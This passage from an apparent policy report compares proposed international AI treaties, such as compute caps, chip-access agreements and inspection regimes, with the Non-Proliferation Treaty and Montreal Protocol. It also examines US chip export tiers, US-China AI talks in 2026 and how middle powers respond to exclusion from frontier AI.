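A cutoff based on chips would start a race to buy them. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so a year's notice would give states that could get the chips enough time to build one. Because supply is limited, early buyers would push up prices and leave fewer chips for others. Export controls have already had a similar effect. In November 2023, weeks after the United States tightened its controls, the Chinese company Tencent told investors that it had stockpiled enough Nvidia chips for at least two more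 generations of its model.

If the upper tier brought duties instead of privileges, developers would try to stay out of it. They could stop training just below the compute threshold or keep their best models private.

No government has announced an AI cutoff of this kind, so there is no direct evidence of how large a rush would be. The closest prediction is about the end of a restriction, where Finke expects that developers confident a compute limit would expire could use its last months to prepare for larger runs.

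A past date would prevent this rush, but drafters would struggle to choose one that looked fair. The exact date made no difference to who qualified under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but for AI a few months could. If the line were 150 points on Epoch AI's index, China would be in the lower tier with a cutoff of 1 January 2026 but in the upper tier with a cutoff of 1 May 2026. Even with the later date, China's tier could be disputed, because the error margin on the Chinese model Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148 to 159.

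A past cutoff date would also depend on private records. A company could claim that an unreleased model had passed the threshold before the cutoff, and outsiders could check only the company's own logs. Governments could reduce this problem by asking developers to register their models and training records when talks begin, and by warning that later training runs may not count.

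## Freezes, caps and phases in proposed AI agreements

Researchers have drafted several AI agreements in enough detail to compare with older treaties. The drafts below give some states votes, chips or existing models that the rest lack. None of them reserves the most powerful models for states that had trained them by a certain date, the way the NPT reserves nuclear weapons.

### What happens to models that already exist

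An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would have required every party to ban the development, transfer, possession and use of any AI system above 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban would have covered GPT-4, which OpenAI had released to the public in March 2023 and which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train by common estimates. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have had to follow safety rules. Any state could join on the same terms, two ratifications would bring the treaty into force, and the parties would review the limits every year. Like the NPT, the draft included a duty to negotiate in good faith on ending an arms race but set no deadline.

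*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) keeps the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP proposed two years earlier for new models, but lets people go on using old ones. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with present methods. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded the limit, and developers had published the weights of many. Scher and colleagues concluded that nobody could stop people from using those models, but that inspectors could stop large modifications to them. Their draft therefore limits further training of any older model to 10²³ FLOP.

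This makes the day the agreement takes effect a cutoff date for models. A company could keep a model that it had trained with 10²⁶ FLOP the day before, but could not train the same model a day later. Developers would know the date in advance. By the draft's figures, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. A company that ran them for the six months before the agreement took effect could use about 1,500 times as much training compute as the limit would later allow. A halt starting on the day of signature would prevent this rush, but the draft doesn't include one.

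Owners of closed models would gain the most from the cutoff, because the draft gives other parties no right to use a model they did not train. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models that the public could use. Under the agreement, rivals could no longer train a larger model to catch up, so a lead of a few months could last for decades. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. The United States could no longer extend its lead, but its companies would keep the models that gave them that lead.

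### Equal duties and unequal votes

The draft by Scher and colleagues puts the same limits on every party, but it gives most decisions to an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. A technical body would run the monitoring under the council's supervision.

| | United States and China | Every other party |
|---|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | May not do it | May not do it |
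| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Need approval from American and Chinese inspectors | Need the same approval |
| Chip clusters larger than 16 H100s | Must declare them and accept monitoring | Must do the same |
| Amendments | Decide, and both must agree | May suggest them |
| Inspections of suspected sites | Decide, and both must agree | May request them |
| Monitoring data | Receive all of it | Receive what the technical body shares |
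| Regular budget | Pay for it | Pay nothing |

The approval rule would apply to quite small projects. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² operations in about a week. If a Brazilian university wanted to train a model with 5 × 10²², an American and a Chinese inspector would have to visit and approve the plan in writing, and either could refuse. The rule would also give each founder a veto over the other's training, so it would constrain the founders as well as smaller states.

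The founders' other powers are harder to defend as mutual restraint. Either founder could block an inspection of its own sites, since the council decides by consensus. Any other party might have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision it had no vote on, although it could reject individual inspectors. The two founders could also amend the agreement for everyone. An NPT amendment needs a majority of all parties and binds only those that ratify it, so the AI draft is more unequal than the NPT on this point.

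Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can react faster, and that no agreement would work without the two leading AI powers. They expect the council to grow and suggest admitting states with significant power or particular influence over AI development. But no article in their proposal sets a test for membership, whereas the Antarctic Treaty specifies what a new party must do to gain a vote. Both founders would have to agree to any addition. Each new member would also gain a veto, which gives existing members a reason to keep the council small.

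A state that stayed out would be in a worse position than a non-member of the NPT. Parties would normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines that make them. If it trained a model above the limits anyway, this would count under the draft as an attempt to build superintelligence, and any party could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. A member could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. The draft offers members supervised use of chips, but relies heavily on penalties to make joining better than staying out.

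An appendix describes six stages, which Scher and colleagues call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration on responsible AI, and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange yearly confidential reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs.
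3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the time to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. They allow its development once they have solved those problems.

The stages have no dates and apply to the agreement as a whole. A country that joined in the fourth stage would face the full limits at once, unlike a developing country under the Montreal Protocol.

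### Chips for states that pass inspection

An agreement could also control who gets advanced AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that lacks adequate oversight of frontier training. A new international agency would set the standards and help check that states meet them. The proposal is modelled on the NPT, which makes nuclear exports conditional on inspections.

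A state that failed the inspection could improve its rules and ask again. This makes the agreement's upper tier more open than the NPT's, and states would qualify through oversight instead of a dangerous act. But the members would judge whether a state had passed, and Belfield expects the members to be the United States and its allies. Chinese membership looked unlikely because of China's rivalry with the United States, its objections to American export controls and the risk of espionage. Belfield accepts that critics could say the arrangement divides states unfairly, as they say of the NPT.

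The agreement could start with very few members, because most of the supply chain for advanced chips runs through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield adds that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them outdated, so members could keep up the pressure by withholding each new generation. Stockpiles like Tencent's can still delay the effect.

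Belfield's plan has four phases: a register of chips, audits of who holds them, security features built into them, and finally refusing to supply chips to states that fail inspection. As in the appendix by Scher and colleagues, the phases build up the controls and give no group of countries extra time.

The plan also assumes that frontier models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. Belfield warned that it would be much less attractive if developers found far more efficient methods. The assumption has weakened, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Withholding chips would still limit how many copies of a model a state could run, but it might not stop the state from training one.

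### Oversight instead of a ban

A compute threshold can also trigger inspections instead of an outright ban. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) proposed a treaty under which any developer that exceeded a threshold would need audits of its model, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

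Under such a treaty, a country's influence would depend partly on having an institute. In early 2025 the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada, Singapore, France and the European Union had one, or a similar body. China had no official institute, though researchers had identified five organisations that did parts of an institute's work. The most thorough tests require access and security clearances that an institute may get only for models developed in its own country. Other governments would then have to trust an American institute's judgement of American models, or a Chinese institute's judgement of Chinese models.

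The threshold would matter as much as the procedure. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Miotti's proposal would apply safety rules from 10²¹ FLOP and a ban from 10²⁴. Some of the other proposals would let only a joint international laboratory train models above a second, higher threshold. States would then not have to choose which of them may train such models, but they would still have to agree on who controlled the laboratory.

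### How a limit ends, and what to do about outsiders

Finke asks when an agreement should relax its limits, assuming that China and the members of NATO have signed a cap on training compute. He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or end it.

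Each possible condition for raising the cap has a weakness. If the cap rose after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to prevent the increase could cause an accident. If it rose once the members had created a joint AI project, any state essential to the project could block the increase by refusing to take part. Progress in safety research would be the most accurate condition, but nobody has defined how much progress would be enough.

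The five-year term gives every party some leverage, much as the NPT's first term of 25 years did. But unlike the NPT, this agreement could lapse at the end of its first term, which also helps parties that want the cap to disappear.

Finke also considers a state outside the agreement that buys enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. A party could then withdraw on four months' notice, which is as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. But if the parties took two months to notice the construction, the cap would bind them until the sixth month, while the outsider could start training in the fourth.

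Scher and colleagues would bind a departing member for twelve months and rely on export bans and threats to stop the outsider. Their version is safer if those measures work, because one nervous member cannot quickly restart the race. If the measures fail, members would still be bound while the outsider caught up. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

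### Where talks between the United States and China stand

Finke's scenario needs China's signature, and the draft by Scher and colleagues needs both the United States and China as founders. The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but their talks so far cover much less than these proposals would require. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). In July, *US-China AI rivalry, part 1* (Li, 2026) described the meeting planned for September as the first official AI dialogue under President Donald Trump.

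Chinese and US negotiators discussed AI that month during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work towards military crisis communications.

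Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Trump and Xi agreed to call AI "super intelligence". But in the statements about the dialogue quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), only the White House used that name, and the Chinese government still said "AI". This could confuse treaty drafters, because the White House's name for AI in general is now almost the same as "artificial superintelligence", which Scher and colleagues want to ban and define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

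Both governments planned another exchange for November. On 23 October, The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda* (2026) cited sources who said officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible outcome of the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen.

The incident channel resembles part of the second stage in the appendix by Scher and colleagues. That stage also includes yearly reports on powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs, and the September statements on AI contained no commitment to either. Agreeing to talk after an accident is weak evidence that either government would let the other's inspectors approve its training runs.

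An equal cap would not last long without China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even a pact between the two countries would probably give them only a couple of years before someone else caught up, unless they enforced it worldwide. Belfield's agreement could start without China and build on existing export controls. This makes it the easiest of these drafts to start, but also the most likely to divide states by alliance.

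The length of negotiations also matters. The United States and the Soviet Union took two years to move from separate drafts of the NPT in 1965 to identical ones in 1967. If better methods keep bringing a sixfold gain each year, a similar delay would make any threshold in an AI draft 36 times too high.

### Three rules applied to the same four states

This example uses imaginary states and invented numbers to show how a nuclear-style freeze, an equal cap and a Montreal-style schedule would differ. Aldor leads in AI and Belmar is close behind. Corin is rich but new to the field, and Dessa is poor and has few chips. The first table gives the largest training run, in FLOP, that each state could carry out without a treaty.

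| State | Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldor | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |
| Belmar | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| Corin | 10²³ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Dessa | 10²¹ | 10²² | 10²³ |

The three rules are:

- **Freeze:** A state that has trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP by year 0 may train anything. All others must stay at or below 10²⁴ permanently.
- **Equal cap:** No state may go above 10²⁴.
- **Schedule:** Aldor and Belmar must keep to 10²⁴ from year 0. Corin and Dessa may go up to 10²⁵ until year 10, when the limit of 10²⁴ applies to them too.

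Suppose a state loses 10 points for every factor of ten by which a treaty reduces its largest training run. Membership gives it 5 points for access to chips, and another 30 for security if no other state trains above 10²⁴. A state that stays out gets neither benefit. The second table assumes that the other three states join and that training methods do not improve.

| Rule | State | Limit in years 0, 5 and 10 | Net gain from joining | Would rather stay out |
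|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Aldor | None | 35, 35, 35 | Never |
| Freeze | Belmar | 10²⁴ throughout | −5, −15, −25 | Always |
| Freeze | Corin | 10²⁴ throughout | 5, −5, −15 | Years 5 and 10 |
| Freeze | Dessa | 10²⁴ throughout | 5, 5, 5 | Never |
| Equal cap | Aldor | 10²⁴ throughout | 15, 5, −5 | Year 10 |
| Equal cap | Belmar | 10²⁴ throughout | 25, 15, 5 | Never |
| Equal cap | Corin | 10²⁴ throughout | 35, 25, 15 | Never |
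| Equal cap | Dessa | 10²⁴ throughout | 35, 35, 35 | Never |
| Schedule | Aldor | 10²⁴ throughout | 15, −25, −5 | Years 5 and 10 |
| Schedule | Belmar | 10²⁴ throughout | 25, −15, 5 | Year 5 |
| Schedule | Corin | 10²⁵, 10²⁵, 10²⁴ | 35, 35, 15 | Never |
| Schedule | Dessa | 10²⁵, 10²⁵, 10²⁴ | 35, 5, 35 | Never |

Under the freeze, Belmar is in much the same position as India in 1968, because it narrowly misses the cutoff and the treaty leaves its strongest rival free to continue. Aldor could get Belmar to join by paying 5 in year 0, but would have to pay 25 by year 10. If Belmar stays out and trains above 10²⁴, Aldor loses the security it wanted from the treaty, and its gain falls from 35 to 5.

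Under the equal cap, every state stays in the agreement for at least five years. Aldor gives up the most, and by year 10 it would rather leave. But if it valued security at 40 instead of 30, it would stay throughout. Whether an equal cap lasts therefore depends on how much the leading state fears other states' models. Under the freeze, greater fear would not keep Belmar in, because Aldor would still be training.

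The schedule fails in year 5, when Corin can train with ten times as much compute as the two leaders. The extra training could give Corin an advantage over its rivals, whereas extra CFCs threatened no country in particular. That advantage would outlast the grace period, since a model trained in year 9 would still work in year 11. The treaty would therefore have to ban the use of such models too, as Miotti's draft would have done, but the ban would be unenforceable if Corin published the weights.

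A grace period would be safer for duties that don't directly limit capability. Scher and colleagues propose giving every party 120 days to find its chip clusters larger than 16 H100s and move them into monitored buildings. Dessa has few officials to do this, so the treaty could give it two years for the smallest of these clusters while holding it to the same training limit as everyone else. A state could use the extra time to hide chips, a risk Scher and colleagues raise about slower timetables in general.

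## How states outside the AI frontier respond to exclusion

The United States already sorts countries into tiers for access to AI chips, without a treaty. In June 2026 it briefly cut off all foreign users from two of the strongest AI models. Other governments' reactions to these measures are the closest available evidence of how they would respond to a treaty club for AI.

### Three tiers of chip buyers

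In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on AI chip exports to every country. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). The top tier contained the United States and 18 allies, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), and exporters could send chips there without a licence. BIS would normally refuse sales to the bottom tier, which contained countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Most other countries, including India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, were in the middle tier. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that officials would normally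 approve sales to each of these countries until it reached a fixed allocation, and then refuse them.

Approved companies could build data centres abroad on top of those allocations. For example, an American company with worldwide approval and 100,000 controlled chips had to keep at least 50,000 in the United States and at least 75,000 in the top tier, including those in the United States. It could install no more than 7,000 in any single country outside that tier. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model.

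BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justifies its country tiers by weighing the risk that chips or models would reach hostile users against the benefits of wider use and the aim of keeping America's lead. A country's tier therefore depended on how much the US government trusted it, not on a past act such as a nuclear test.

The Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objects, among other things, that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

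The United States then made separate decisions about individual countries. In July 2026 it moved the Emirates into a more favoured group. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets Emirati government agencies and two Emirati AI companies receive advanced chips without a licence. The stated reasons include military cooperation, good export controls and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. The two companies must become American by 6 April 2027 or apply again. In effect the Emirates graduated, but the decision does not set out what another country would have to do to follow. Even China gained some access, through a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register that allows licensed sales of certain chips, up to half the quantity shipped to American customers.

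The current rules date from 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), they formally remove most of the 2025 rule, which was still in the regulations, but add licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS added these because of the risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, so an American company in São Paulo can get chips more easily than a Brazilian one. The rules also restrict chips for data centres, anywhere in the world, that rent out more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power to companies from China or other embargoed countries. BIS (2026) presents this as closing a way around the existing limits. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

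### Models that foreigners could not use

Access to models changed even faster. In the Carnegie Endowment study *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) recount that Anthropic gave governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, in June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to end all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government also kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. It later lifted both restrictions, but the fifteen countries had learned that being partners did not protect their access.

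### What other governments have said and done

India and many developing countries judge AI governance mainly by who can use frontier models and on what conditions, according to GCSP's opinion article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). At India's international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the American science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected multilateral governance in favour of deals with individual countries, according to *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune. The essay compares these deals with the American programme of the 1950s that shared nuclear technology under American oversight. Pakistan later faced American sanctions over its own nuclear programme, and the essay concludes that the expertise had only been "leased".

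India is also a supplier of AI. Dhanani (2026) argues in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* that China, India and the Gulf states are expanding their AI offerings, which gives other developing countries more choice.

All 193 UN members could attend the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for locked-in access for developing countries. A UN scientific panel reported that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. It also argued that the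 divide between countries comes from unequal capacity to influence AI's development, and that access alone would not close it. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

Later in July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese Premier Li Qiang had proposed in 2025. According to the Express Tribune essay, President Xi Jinping called it an answer "to the call of the Global South" and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Participants in a Brookings discussion, whom Tanner and colleagues quote anonymously, were doubtful. They said that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, and that China had done more to build capacity abroad by releasing open-weight models.

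Chinese experts describe their country's role differently. In AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that AI governance cannot become a closed club of a few technological powers. An essay from CICIR, a Chinese foreign-policy think tank, says that only China and the United States can lead the world towards an effective framework.

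The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which works on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined in June 2026, including Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama, which brought the total to 24. The Brookings participants said that many signatories want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes some Latin American commentators' worry that a country that runs its power grid or ports on a foreign company's AI could lose updates during a diplomatic dispute.

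*China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes African developers' choice between American and Chinese models as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency. Their governments may care more about control. But the leaders of Rwanda, Nigeria, Namibia and Togo have joined executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic on a UN-backed commission whose priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline.

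Gulf governments have bargained directly with the United States, and the Emirates' new status suggests that bargaining can work for a country with money to invest. Chatham House warns that junior partners have few options if the superpower's priorities change.

### Four futures for middle powers

The Carnegie study is about what countries between the two AI superpowers and the poorest states should do. Its four scenarios vary by how fast frontier AI improves and by the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open-weight or other cheap alternatives. Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap. The table places the other three scenarios according to what their names suggest. Its last column is an inference about the options of joining a bloc, building at home and relying on open-weight models.

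| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Most promising option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | A bloc, for states with something the leader needs |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | A bloc at first, with more time for a group of states to build its own model |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Open-weight models, adopted quickly |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Open-weight models, with little to gain from building |

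In Chokepoint World, the United States could restrict access to the best AI systems and would have good reason to. A middle power's best option may then be a role in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut it off. Winter-Levy and colleagues find this kind of leverage valuable in almost every future they consider. The Netherlands has it through ASML's chip-making machines, but most countries have nothing comparable.

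Almost no middle power could build a frontier model alone. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, the Carnegie fellow estimates that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also concludes that no middle power alone can match the United States or China, but that middle powers together could preserve some choice.

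Open-weight models cost far less, but the best one is about three months behind the leading models, a gap that matters more when progress is fast. If leading models gain 12 points a year on some scale, a three-month gap equals 3 points. If they gain 24, it equals 6. States that use these models also depend on a few companies, mostly Chinese, to keep publishing them. The Brookings participants saw signs that commercial pressure was making Chinese developers less open.

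A state that joins a bloc can try to make itself hard to abandon. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting* suggests hosting data centres in return for guaranteed access, using frontier AI widely, and investing in the companies that make it. The economist Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, objects that this would only deepen Europe's dependence on American companies. The events of June 2026 support part of that objection, since contracts with an American company were no help once the US government intervened.

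### The case that an AI club would be resented

The argument that a closed group of AI powers would meet the same resentment as the nuclear powers has five premises.

1. *Members would keep something valuable that others could not have.* This fits the chip rules, and any treaty that let companies keep closed models trained before a cutoff date. It fits an equal cap on future training less well.
2. *Outsiders would see no good reason for the dividing line.* Washington's trust is a reason for Washington. Even the Trump administration described the middle tier of 2025 as a downgrade.
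3. *Members would go on using what they called too dangerous for others.* India made this complaint about deterrence in the "nuclear apartheid" debate. The American AI Action Plan, which the Express Tribune essay quotes, aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", so outsiders could make it about AI too.
4. *Nothing would hold members to their promises.* The disarmament article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no deadline, and American access to AI models has so far had no guarantee.
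5. *Outsiders would act on their resentment.* Nuclear history gives only partial support, since resentful states mostly stayed in the treaty and resisted new duties.

The fifth premise may be stronger for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. A country that loses access to an American model can download a Chinese one the same day, whereas a country that could not buy an American reactor had few other suppliers, and a reactor took years to build. According to the Brookings participants, some firms are already turning to Chinese models where American ones are less accessible or affordable. Price may explain this shift as well as resentment does.

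Meetings between the leading powers could add to excluded states' grievance. The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman calls the summit both inconsequential and "chilling". He expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make smaller nations more dependent.

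### Replies to the argument

One reply is that most states would lose nothing real, because they could not build a frontier model anyway. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning*, a paper by Anton Leicht and Dean Ball, describes middle powers as free of a race "they were never going to win". They could focus on adapting AI to their own economies. This reply works for Togo but is weaker for France or South Korea. Most countries could not have built a nuclear bomb in 1968 either, and the strongest objections came from India, which nearly could. As training gets cheaper, a permanent ban would also prevent more states each year from building models they otherwise could.

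Defenders of a club can also point out that AI's dangers reach everyone. The GCSP article lists four that governments widely recognise: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that recent models have made middle powers anxious about their cybersecurity. These shared dangers give outsiders a reason to want limits on the leaders, and perhaps to accept limits themselves. Outsiders also have a claim to a vote, since they would suffer from decisions they had no part in. In Geneva, however, the shared dangers did not lead governments to rank safety first.

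Access to existing models may be worth more to an excluded state than the right to train new ones. Grigorian (2026) argues in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that indebted governments have little money for AI industrial policy but can help their businesses adopt the technology. Suppose access is worth 50 a year to a state, and a frontier model of its own would be worth 100. If the state has a 5 per cent chance of building one, the right to train is worth only 5. Suppose also that each year there is a 20 per cent chance that the leader cuts off access, and that the state would lose 100 if this happened. Access is then worth 50 − 20 = 30, so a poor state would give up training for access even without a guarantee. A richer state with a 40 per cent chance of success would not, because its right to train is worth 40. If the leader guaranteed access, access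 would be worth 50 and the richer state would accept too. A guarantee would therefore matter most to states with a better chance of building their own model, which are also the most likely to resent exclusion.

### Terms asked for and terms offered

| Term | Who has asked | What governments or drafts have offered |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Guterres, for developing countries; many Pax Silica signatories | Anthropic's programme for fifteen countries, which Washington interrupted; Chinese open-weight models, without a promise of future ones |
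| Computing power | The Emirates, in talks with Washington | Licence-free chips for approved Emirati buyers; supervised use of chips in the draft by Scher and colleagues; chips for states that pass inspection in Belfield's |
| Votes | Cai, on behalf of the Global South | A seat for every state at the UN dialogue, which makes no binding rules; no vote for ordinary parties in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
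| Money and training | Governments in Geneva, which ranked capacity-building first | China's 5,000 training places; American grants for supply-chain tracking, starting with a pilot in Panama |
| An end date | None of the governments above | A five-year term in Finke's proposal |

No government has offered anything like the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. The American grants range from $1 million to $50 million each and pay for moving chips and minerals through customs faster. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the founders would pay for inspections but not for the cost of adopting AI.

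States outside the frontier have mostly asked for access and capacity, which the leading states could grant without letting anyone else train a frontier model. But the export licences and company programmes that provide them can end at short notice. A treaty could turn these into obligations, with notice periods and a dispute procedure, but only if the United States and China gave up some of the freedom they now use to reward friends and put pressure on rivals. Downloaded model weights are the only form of access that nobody can withdraw, but also the hardest to reconcile with limits on dangerous models.
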